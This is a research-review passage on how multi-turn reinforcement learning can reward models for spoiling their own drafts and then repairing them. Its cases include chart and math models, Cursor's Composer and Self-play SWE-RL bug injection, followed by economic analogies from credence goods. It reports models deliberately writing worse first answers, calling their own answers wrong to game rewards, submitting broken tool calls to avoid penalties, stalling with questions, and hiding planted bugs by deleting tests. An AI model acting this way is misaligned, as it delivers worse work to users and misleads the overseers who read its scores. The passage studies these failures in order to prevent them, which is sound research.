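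The smallest faults bring the largest net gain in reward. If the first version of a chart omits one of its ten text labels, the text score falls from 1 to about 0.95. Because text is one of four parts, the whole score falls by about 0.013. At w = 0.5, this lowers the reward by less than 0.01, while restoring the label adds 0.1.

There is no sign that the model learned to create problems and then solve them. Even counting any increase in score as an improvement, only 2.2% of charts improved at w = 0.5. At w = 1, only 1.4% improved, although the model changed its code nearly every time.

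The likely reason is that the model was bad at revising. Before reinforcement learning, its second versions were worse than its first on average, even among charts that ran both times. Almost any revision improves a chart with a large fault, but with w = 0.5, creating large faults no longer increased the reward. A small fault needs a precise repair that doesn't break anything else. The model's safest policy was therefore to write the best chart it could and leave it unchanged, and it repeated its code exactly in 55.6% of cases.

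If this is right, the first-attempt reward worked partly because the model was weak. A model that could reliably restore a missing label could easily have collected 0.1 by leaving one out and then restoring it. A bonus proportional to the size of the improvement would remove this incentive if its rate were lower than w, because each point taken off the first version's score would then reduce the reward by more than the bonus added back.

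### Training only the second version

Tang and colleagues still wanted a model that could revise, which the first-attempt reward hadn't produced, so they stopped training the first version for a while. In what they call *shared-first-turn* training, the model writes one first version and then eight different second versions that all start from it. GRPO compares the eight with each other, so spoiling the first version can't give any of them an advantage. It also updates only the second turn.

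Afterwards they trained both turns together again, with no bonus and no reward for the first version. They also tried a *turn-wise* method, in which half of the training samples were ordinary single attempts.

| Training | First score | Second score | Average change on charts that ran both times | Improved | Got worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns together | 81.8 | 83.9 | +0.21 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
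| Turn-wise | 82.7 | 83.4 | +0.05 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Shared first turn | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first turn, then both together | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| The same, with w = 0.5 and b = 0.1 in the second stage | 83.7 | 83.5 | −0.03 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

The two-stage method produced the best final score of any run, 86.0, without making first versions worse. First versions even improved during the first stage, when training didn't reward them, much as first answers did when Cho and colleagues trained only the second turn.

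The order of the stages mattered. When the researchers trained both turns together before using the shared first turn, the model repeated its code 46.7% of the time. They suggest that the first stage had made the model's outputs too uniform for it to explore revisions.

Genuine revision produced an average gain of only 0.55 points, compared with 10.1 points for the model that spoiled its own drafts. A large gain between attempts should therefore make a developer suspicious, at least when the first attempts are worse than the model can do when it has only one try.

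### Answers that are easy to call wrong

In the mathematics experiment, reported in *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had one model solve a problem, check its solution step by step, and judge it "correct" or "wrong". The episode ended if the verdict was "correct"; otherwise the model tried again. The model received a reward of 1 for each right answer and 1 for each accurate verdict, plus a SCoRe-style bonus when a second answer improved on the first.

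A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with per-turn credit, solved 62.2% of problems on the first attempt and 65.2% after revision. The same model trained on single answers solved 61.6% on the first attempt.

The researchers then tried removing the reward for the first answer, so that it earned 1 only if the model went on to judge it accurately. Judging an honest attempt at a hard problem is difficult, and before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its own answers accurately only 30.3% of the time. An arbitrary answer is much easier to judge because it is almost certainly wrong.

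Jiang and colleagues report that the model drifted towards exactly this. It gave arbitrary first answers, called nearly all of them wrong, and was rewarded for that verdict. It then revised its answers, and its final accuracy rose as usual. As with the charts, someone watching only the final answers would have seen nothing odd.

They report that "wrong recall" fell to zero, but they probably named the wrong measure. They define wrong recall as the share of wrong answers that the model correctly identifies as wrong, which should be close to one for a model that calls nearly everything wrong. *Correct recall*, the share of right answers that the model recognises as right, should fall to zero. The model revises an answer only after judging it wrong, so if it had usually judged its arbitrary first answers correct, its final answers could not have improved on them.

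This differs slightly from a manufactured defect as defined earlier. Training credited the first answer when the model detected the fault in it, but not when the model repaired that fault. The effect on the first answer was much the same.

Another of their tests produced invented defects. When they let credit flow back from later turns to the verdict, the model began to call every answer wrong, including the right ones. A little arithmetic shows why, if later rewards count in full:

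| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 1, and the episode ends | 0, then 1 for giving the right answer again |
| The answer is wrong | 0, and the episode ends | 1, then 1 more if the revision succeeds |

A model that can repeat a right answer never earns less reward for calling its answer "wrong" than for calling it "correct", and it earns more whenever the answer really is wrong. The model could therefore stop checking and always ask for another turn. Here, correct recall fell to zero and wrong recall rose to one, as expected from the definitions.

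The reward for each verdict was accurate in both tests. The problem came from crediting an earlier turn with a reward meant for a later one. Jiang and colleagues' remedy was to credit each turn with its own reward, as in SCoRe.

### A sighting without figures

In an appendix to *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, researchers at Microsoft Research note that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer gives it an incentive to make that answer worse, and that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They don't say which model did this, under which version of the reward, or how much worse its first answers became.

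*Self-Disagreement* teaches a model when to give in to an objection. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer. It then returns to its first role, judges whether the answer proposed in the challenge is correct, and gives a final answer. Training rewards the first and final answers jointly.

The published reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for an accurate ruling and 1 for a right final answer. If the first answer and the challenge are both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 instead, because the model has to find it unaided. There are also penalties of 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and for failing to accept a valid challenge. When the ruling is accurate and the final answer right, the totals are:

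| First answer | Challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 |

A wrong first answer can therefore earn at most the same reward as a right one, so the model gains nothing by planting a fault, even if it always fixes it. Recovering from a wrong answer is also hard. On the researchers' test set, when neither the first answer nor the challenge was right, the trained Qwen model found the right answer only 4.3% of the time, though a planted fault would be easier to undo than these real failures.

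So the published formula gives a model no incentive to spoil its first answer, and the observed behavior probably came from a different version. The point for a correct first answer seems to remove that incentive. Without it, the first row of the table would fall to 1.4 and the last would stay at 2.4.

The researchers checked whether the exploit had affected their reported results. The table below gives first-answer accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks and, for the trained models, three training runs. The "first answer only" models trained on the same questions but had no second turn, so they are the most useful comparison.

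| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| First answer only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 36.9% |
| SCoRe with α = 10 | 55.3% | 32.9% |

Self-Disagreement did at least as well as single-answer training on Qwen and equally well on Gemma. This is better evidence against planted faults than a rise over the untrained model would be, since a model could improve overall even if planting faults had cancelled part of the gain. There is no sign of a general decline, though an average could still hide faults planted on a few kinds of question.

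Another test checked whether the model had improved by copying the challenge's answer. A version rewarded only for its first answer copied the challenge 69% of the time. Versions rewarded for accurate rulings copied it only about 40% of the time, so the gains didn't come from copying.

### Rewards for repair that did no visible harm

The last row of the table is an independent test of SCoRe. The Microsoft researchers kept its original bonus of α = 10 and its per-turn credit, so none of the bonus was credited to the first answer. Qwen's first answers improved by two points and were slightly more accurate than with single-answer training.

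The results for Gemma are less clear. The accuracy of its first answers rose from 27.0% to 32.9%, but single-answer training reached 37.0%. The three SCoRe runs also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points against 0.4. The bonus is unlikely to have caused the gap, given how credit was assigned. For half of the training, SCoRe penalises the model for changing its first answers, which leaves less time to improve them. About 5% of Gemma's first attempts during SCoRe training also failed to follow the required format.

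Jiang and colleagues also ran SCoRe, mainly with α = 1, and got a similar result. First answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% after single-answer training. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 32.0% and 32.4%. They also tried α = 5 and α = 10 and found no benefit.

These results are reassuring about SCoRe as designed, but not about training in which the first turn gets credit for a large repair bonus.

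*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that seems to favour a bad first program. It trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on possible bugs and write a corrected version, all in one response. GRPO scored the whole response, and part of the reward was an "efficiency" term that included the improvement from the first program to the last.

With one round of reflection and the published reward weights, a model earns about 2.5 if its program is right both times and about 3.5 if the program fails completely and then passes. Both figures leave out a smaller term for progress between versions. If the repair fails, the model still earns about 1 for using the right format. Starting with a broken program therefore yields more reward on average than starting with a correct one if the model can repair it more than about 60% of the time.

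The results show no obvious sign that it did so. In a single attempt, without the prompt that asks for reflection, the model solved 94.5% of HumanEval problems, up from 89.0% before training. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, its score rose from 37.8% to 52.2%. With reflection, it reached 95.7% on HumanEval and 54.1% on LiveCodeBench. The researchers infer from this that the model usually gets the program right first and then tidies it up.

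That is plausible, but the single-attempt scores can't show whether it is true because they come from a different prompt. A model could write good programs when it expects one try and worse ones when it expects to revise. On HumanEval, the model wrote about 2,700 tokens of reasoning before its first program without the reflection prompt, and about 1,740 with it. The shorter reasoning may be more efficient, as the researchers believe, or the model may take less care over a draft it can correct. Scoring the first program under the reflection prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

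The same caution applies to Baronio and colleagues' work on code for graphics processors. Their model trained on single attempts did slightly better than their multi-turn model when given one turn, but worse when given several. Since their reward formula contains no bonus for repair, the multi-turn model's weaker first attempt looks like a side effect of learning to use later turns.

### Larger models and longer tasks

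All of these models are small by current standards. The chart model has 7 billion parameters, and the largest, Baronio and colleagues' model for graphics-processor code, has 32 billion. It isn't obvious whether a larger model would be more or less likely to learn to create problems and then fix them. A larger model makes fewer accidental mistakes, so training has fewer faulty episodes to reinforce. But it is also better at repairs, so planting a fault earns it more reward under any formula that rewards planted faults.

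The tasks were also short, with two answers and at most a critique or verdict in between. In longer tasks, an agent can earn rewards for many intermediate steps, and other failures may appear first. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent earned 10 for a working fix and lost 2 if it never submitted anything. It also earned 0.1 for every correctly formatted step, so twenty of these steps cancelled the penalty for never submitting.

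When the researchers added these rewards together, the share of tasks in which the agent submitted its work fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. They attribute the drop to step rewards that were much easier to earn than the reward for a working fix. When they withheld the step rewards from episodes with a bad outcome, the share rose to 93.8%, although the agent still solved almost none of the tasks. The agent had learned to collect rewards for working without finishing the job. This is a simpler way to exploit a similar weakness than planting faults, which the agent hadn't done.

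In the experiments where first attempts got worse, the fault also affected only a draft. The model replaced the bad chart or arbitrary answer one turn later, and the final result was about as good as it would have been otherwise, except when the chart bonus was largest. A fault in a shared codebase could do more harm, because other people may build on it before the agent repairs it.

A draft can still reach a user, however. The chart model's first prompt is only a request for code that reproduces a picture, with no mention of a second turn. A user who made that request to the model trained with the 0.1 bonus, and didn't ask for a revision, would have received code that failed to run about a third of the time.

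## Can the incentive act across tasks and rounds of training?

The chart model spoiled its code and then improved it within one episode, so a single total reward covered both steps. A coding agent in a company might leave a bug on Monday and receive a ticket (a logged request for work) about it on Friday. By then, training may already have scored Monday's episode and gone on to later ones. The incentive can act across that gap only if Monday's work gets credit for Friday's reward.

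An agent can be rewarded for fixing a fault that it introduced in an earlier task or round of training. It may keep working on the same codebase and encounter its own bugs. A company may retrain its agent on records of live use, which include requests to fix what the agent broke. Some developers also reward a model for creating problems on purpose, because they need repair tasks for training.

### When an agent's own bugs come back

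Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each ticket it closes, and each ticket is a separate episode. On Monday it adds a feature, along with a bug that the tests miss, and earns 1. On Friday it fixes the bug and earns another 1. These rewards lead to two separate updates, one for what the agent wrote on Monday and one for the repair. A clean version of the feature would also have earned 1 on Monday, so training doesn't favor the buggy one. This is true for any discount factor, because discounting applies only within an episode.

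The agent may still leave many bugs, since it loses no reward for those the tests miss. But that is carelessness, and rewarding the later repairs doesn't make it worse.

Longer episodes would change this. If one episode covers a week of tickets on the same codebase, the reward for fixing a bug on Friday also reinforces leaving it there on Monday, either discounted or in full. But leaving the bug benefits the agent only if it raises the week's total reward, which isn't certain when the agent already has a long queue. For example, an agent with 60 hours can close 12 ordinary tickets that take 5 hours each. If it leaves a bug in each piece of work and can fix that bug in 1 hour, it closes two tickets every 6 hours, or 20 in all. If its own bugs also took 5 hours to fix, it would close 12 either way. With a full queue, the incentive depends on the agent's own bugs being quicker to fix than the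 other tickets.

Selection between agents can have the same effect without longer episodes. If a developer runs ten versions of an agent for a month, each on its own codebase, then keeps and copies the two that closed the most tickets, the ranking includes tickets for bugs the agents introduced themselves. A version that leaves bugs and later fixes them can therefore rank higher, and copying it also copies its tendency to leave bugs. This can happen even if no algorithm traces a ticket back to the action that caused the bug. In effect, the month becomes one long episode in which all of the agent's actions share credit for the total number of tickets closed.

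*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that selection already acts on AI agents. Training loops carry rewarded instances of a model into the next round and drop the others, and customers give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. An automated scorer that checks only whether a task is complete rewards completion in every situation, including those the agent created. How far this can change agents depends on what passes from one job to the next. If two instances have the same weights, instructions and saved notes, choosing between them has no lasting effect. If they differ in any of these, a customer who counts finished jobs could end up favouring the one that makes more work for itself.

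### An early demonstration

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the general problem of algorithms whose behaviour changes their own inputs, which it calls *auto-induced distributional shift*. In its main example, a news service scores a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict its users better, or by changing the audience so that clicks are easier to predict. Bugs that return as tickets are also a shift of this kind, because the agent's work changes which tasks it gets. Such shifts can be harmless or even useful, as with a collision alarm, which is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts.

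Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. If an agent earns a reward for each ticket it closes, the incentive to leave bugs may be present all along but hidden because the episodes are separate. An engineer could then reveal it by changing the training algorithm, without changing the reward.

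They tested this with a very simple game, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. In each round it chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it chose in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A coding agent would face the same choice if leaving a bug lowered its reward on the current ticket by 0.5 but led to a new ticket worth 1. The agent in the experiment had a discount factor of 0, so it was expected to ignore the next round and defect every time. The researchers wanted this behaviour, and ordinary training produced it.

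Then they added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same, but agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. More frequent copying also made cooperation more likely.

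A test with prediction instead of actions had a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess was always 0. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number removed all the randomness from the first in the next round. Ordinary training settled on guessing 0, while population-based training often produced learners that gave up accuracy on the second number to make the first easier to predict.

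Part of the explanation is that an outer loop can judge a learner over a longer period than the learner's own updates do. But cooperation also appeared when the copying happened after every round and the ranking used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is already benefiting from it. Similarly, a manager who ranks agents only on today's closed tickets could still favour those that left bugs last week, so shortening the evaluation period would not prevent the problem.

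Control experiments support both explanations. When an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, so the agent kept a running estimate of only the immediate reward from each action. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat itself, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation (reward 0) and defection follow defection (reward −0.5), which hid the immediate advantage of defecting.

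So a discount factor of 0, SCoRe's main protection for first answers, isn't a complete safeguard when an agent's past actions shape the situation it faces. GRPO avoids this error if every attempt in a group starts from the same copy of the codebase. Every attempt then starts with the old bug, so GRPO compares only ways of dealing with it.

### Moving agents between codebases

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive, which is its rival in the ranking. For coding agents, this would mean moving each agent to a different codebase before it encountered its own bugs.

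In both simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent copying. With ten learners and copying after every round, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Swapping didn't work in a simulated news service, though. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed the audience and its interests faster. Compared with ordinary recommenders of the same accuracy, they caused more of this shift only once accuracy passed 60%, and less below that. Weak learners may therefore fail to find an exploit that stronger ones use.

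These experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. They are much weaker evidence of how likely this is for a language model. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, the recommender was a one-layer network, and the researchers built the opportunity to act on the incentive into each environment. A company that chooses among a few agent versions each month also applies far weaker selection than an outer loop that copies the best learners every few steps.

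### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer partly on live user interactions. A summary on the developer news site daily.dev describes a loop that turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals and produces a new version of the model every five hours. It reports that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

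This training produced at least two exploits. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, the model learned to write a broken tool call and so avoided the negative reward. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, a broken call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

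In the other exploit, the reward depended partly on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written.

Neither is a manufactured defect. The broken tool call comes closest, because the model made a real and avoidable error that improved its score, but it gained by escaping a penalty, not by earning a reward for a repair. Cursor describes the model as acting deliberately, but as with the chart model, reinforcement of lucky accidents could explain the behaviour just as well.

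Would training like this encourage an agent to leave bugs for later? If an edit earns reward for surviving, the agent loses reward for a bug only if the user finds and removes it before the company stops measuring. Repairing the bug after that can earn reward as a new edit, but as with tickets, that reward goes to the later session, not the one that introduced the bug.

The risk is greater within a single conversation. An agent might write faulty code, then repair it after the user complains. If the company rewards the whole conversation based on the user's satisfaction at the end, the faulty code gets credit too. But it would get more credit than correct code only if the repair earned an extra reward, or if the user rated a conversation with a repaired fault more highly than one in which nothing went wrong.

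Live use also changes the training data. An agent that writes more bugs will receive more repair requests, so its next round of training will contain more repairs. This could make it better at repairing without giving it any incentive to write bugs. But a company may use live results to choose which version of the model to keep, and that choice is an outer loop. A version whose code needs constant fixing has an advantage if the company chooses by the number of edits users accept, but a disadvantage if it chooses by the share of edits that survive.

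### Paying a model to write bugs

The clearest case of rewarding a model for making problems is a training method called Self-play SWE-RL. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a coding agent without bug reports or tests prepared by people. They had one 32-billion-parameter model act as both the injector, which breaks a working codebase, and the solver, which repairs the damage in a separate episode.

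The injector explores the code and works out how to run its tests. It then writes one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed beforehand, that enough of them fail afterwards, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver is given the broken code and a description of the missing tests. The solver earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.

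The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts (typically eight) that fix the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −α if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − (1 + α) · s for anything in between

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives these rewards:

| Successful repairs out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector's reward | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |

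The ideal bug is one that the solver fixes exactly once in eight attempts. The injector can't arrange that precisely, and if it makes a bug too hard, all eight attempts may fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the injector's expected reward is

1 − (1 + α) · [p + (1 − p)⁸]

This is highest when p is about 0.26, whatever the value of α. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2.

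Training with this method raised the model's scores by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model also outperformed a version trained on tasks and tests prepared by people.

### Problems that teach nothing

An injector can also earn its reward with bugs that are useless for training. Wei and colleagues describe several ways it could do this in theory, but don't report observing any of them.

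If the injector controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with whatever probability earns the most reward. If tests must give the same result every time, it can base the random choice on the text of the solver's code, so that the same repair always gets the same result but different repairs get different ones. If it has no control over the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find it. In each case the solver has nothing to learn, and the injector gets nearly the highest expected reward possible.

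A less capable injector could find one type of problem and keep adjusting its difficulty. With multiplication, it could use longer numbers as the solver improved. In software, it could hide the same kind of bug a little better each time, or chain several moderately hard problems together so that the solver had to fix them all.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bugs on large and varied real codebases, and stopping self-play before the injector strays far from its original instructions. In practice they saw a much simpler problem: the model mostly made trivial one-line changes when they just asked it to introduce bugs. Telling it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo past improvements, gave better training tasks.

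The reward for difficulty also had little effect. When the researchers replaced it with a plain reward for passing the automatic checks, the final model was almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug hard. So although this reward creates an incentive to make problems, the experiment is weak evidence that a model can learn which problems earn the most reward.

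### Does credit pass between the two roles?

In this design, the incentive doesn't act across tasks or rounds of training. The injector's output and each repair are rewarded separately, with each repair earning +1 or −1. The two roles' incentives also conflict, since the solver earns more when bugs are easy and the injector earns more when they are hard but not impossible.

Pooling the rewards would reverse the injector's incentive. Suppose a developer adds the injector's reward to those of the eight repair attempts and credits the total to everything the model wrote. At α = 0.8, a bug that one attempt in eight can fix gives a total of 0.775 + 1 − 7 = −5.225, while a bug that every attempt can fix gives −0.8 + 8 = 7.2. The model would then earn the most by creating bugs that it can always repair.

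When the solver fails to repair a bug, the method can also turn the resulting code into a *higher-order bug* for the solver to fix in another episode. Wei and colleagues stop after one such round. They added these bugs because a failed repair resembles the mistakes programmers make, whereas the injector's bugs often consist of missing code.

A solver could fail on purpose to create more work for itself, but it would lose reward by doing so. The failed repair earns −1, and any later success is credited to another episode. If training pooled rewards across episodes, one failure could lead to as many as eight successful repairs of the new bug, for a total of −1 + 8 = 7, compared with +1 for getting it right the first time. Crediting each episode separately removes this incentive, just as per-turn credit did within an episode.

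The shared weights still matter because what the model learns in one role can change how it behaves in the other. When Wei and colleagues trained only the injector, the model got worse at solving software problems. When they trained only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play, the model did worse than when they trained both roles together. Learning to break code therefore seems to help when the model also learns to repair it, but to do harm on its own.

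The injector's instructions are to leave no hint that it introduced a bug on purpose and to delete the tests that would reveal it. The same model later writes repairs. If it used these skills when asked for a repair, its code might pass every test and still contain a hidden fault. The higher benchmark scores are reassuring only about faults that the benchmark's tests can detect. It would be more informative to compare how many new bugs the model introduces during repairs before and after self-play.

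### Planted bugs are easier to fix

It matters a great deal how easily an agent that plants a bug can fix it later. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to produce bugs in two ways. They either told it to introduce a bug, or asked it to add a feature without breaking existing ones and saved the result when it broke a test. Unlike the injector in self-play, the model didn't learn from how hard its bugs were to fix.

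| Model repairing the bug | Planted bugs fixed | Accidental bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Both of the stronger models fixed planted bugs more often than accidental ones. GPT-4o fixed accidental bugs more often, although Sonwane and colleagues describe those as the hardest for all three models.

The difference may come from the size of the changes more than from intention. The changes that caused accidental bugs touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for planted bugs, and were about ten times as long. But an agent that plants a bug in order to repair it has good reason to keep it small. The figures therefore support the earlier suspicion that a model's success at fixing its accidental bugs understates how well it could fix planted ones. Even the figures for planted bugs may be too low, because the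 model repairing them had to find them from a bug report, whereas an agent with notes from its earlier work might know where to look.

A model trained on accidental bugs also did about 2% better than one trained on planted bugs, even though it had roughly half as many examples. A developer who needs repair tasks thus has a practical reason to collect accidental bugs instead of planted ones. Collecting them from a model that isn't later rewarded for repairing them would be safer still.

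Both methods test whether each bug is real. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used a less reliable check when they trained a language model to investigate other models for bad behaviour. With their first two reward formulas, their model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. These are closer to invented defects. They had to include targets with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare.

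### Can the habit spread to other tasks?

A model that learns to create problems in one training environment might also do so in others, where doing so isn't rewarded. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking in general could generalise to deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research. These are much more serious than a bad first draft, but not every exploit necessarily spreads in the same way.

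A behaviour can spread during training even if it isn't itself rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from biology, which describes how selection changes a population. Roughly, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with success, meaning how much the two vary together. In GRPO, an output's advantage is the measure of success.

In the earlier group of four median functions, the one with a bug and a repair had an advantage of +1.73 and the others had −0.58 each. The covariance between the bug and the advantage is 1.73 ÷ 4, or about 0.43, so training makes the bug more common. If the notes in that output also left out the bug, the omission would have the same covariance, and training would reinforce it equally. An agent could learn to conceal its bugs this way even though no reward depends on concealing them.

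*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows that, in a small simulated policy, traits became more common when they went along with reward and rarer when they went against it, though the reward formula included none of them. The same process could affect an agent that works on separate tickets. If hasty repairs pass the tests more often than careful ones but also leave more bugs elsewhere, bugs will accumulate even if the agent is never rewarded for fixing them later. A growing number of returning bugs therefore isn't enough to show that an agent is creating bugs in order to fix them.

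General habits are probably more likely than narrow ones to carry over to other tasks. If a model trains in a hundred environments that reward improvement, a narrow habit such as leaving the legend out of a chart is reinforced in only one, while the general strategy of leaving something out and adding it later can be reinforced in all of them.

*Physics of RL* makes a similar argument about *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. In its mathematical toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is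 meant to help find remedies that address the root cause of misaligned traits.

Tests on trained models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader rewarded one thing and their users wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't always produce reward-seeking.

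None of this shows whether a habit of breaking and fixing things would spread to other tasks. A researcher could test this with the chart model by giving the versions trained with and without the 0.1 bonus a different two-draft task, such as writing an essay or a database query, with no bonus for improvement. If the version trained with the bonus wrote worse first drafts, the habit would have spread beyond charts.

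## What does economics say about sellers who both diagnose and treat?

A reward formula sets what an agent earns for each outcome, much as a garage's price list does for a mechanic. Economists have worked out which price lists make honest advice worthwhile, and a developer could copy several of them. In the standard theory, however, mechanics find faults but never cause them.

### Goods that buyers take on trust

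In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can judge by inspection before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer judges by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, typically repair work, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after the purchase.

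A driver whose car runs again knows the repair was sufficient, but can't tell whether a smaller one would have worked. The driver also may not know whether the garage replaced the part it billed for.

One remedy is to have one garage diagnose the fault and another repair it, but this is often expensive. Darby and Karni point out that once a mechanic has opened a transmission, it is easier to repair it there than to put it back together and start again elsewhere. Similarly, once a coding agent has read through a large codebase to find a bug, it is easier for that agent to fix the bug than for another agent to start again.

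### The standard model

Early models of these markets reached conflicting conclusions. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses a simple model to reproduce most of the earlier results and trace their differences to a few assumptions.

A customer has either a minor or a major problem and knows the probability of each, but not which one it is. A cheap treatment solves only the minor problem, while an expensive one solves both. The seller posts a price for each treatment, then diagnoses which one the customer needs.

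For a worked example, suppose each problem is equally likely and a solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs 6. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The problem is minor | The problem is major |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap treatment | Solved | Not solved (undertreatment) |
| Expensive treatment | Solved at needless cost (overtreatment) | Solved |

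The customer notices something wrong only if the seller undertreats. A seller can also *overcharge*, by providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only the gasket when the leak will soon return, overtreats by replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by replacing the gasket and billing for a new cooler.

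Dulleck and Kerschbamer make four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | All customers have the same chance of a major problem and value a solution equally | Offering different deals to different customers |
| Commitment | After the recommendation, the customer must accept treatment from that seller | Shopping around |
| Liability | The seller can't use the cheap treatment on a major problem | Undertreatment |
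| Verifiability | The seller can't bill for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one | Overcharging |

Their main result is that prices alone can make sellers honest if customers are alike and committed and either liability or verifiability holds. Liability and verifiability lead to different prices.

### Why equal margins make honest advice optimal

If customers can verify which treatment they received but have no protection against undertreatment, the seller will provide whichever treatment has the larger *margin* (price minus cost).

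| Price of cheap / expensive treatment | Margins | What the seller provides | Customer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the expensive treatment | 2 | 2 |
| 4 / 7 | 2 and 1 | Always the cheap treatment | 1 | 2 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 and 1 | The right treatment | 5 | 1 |

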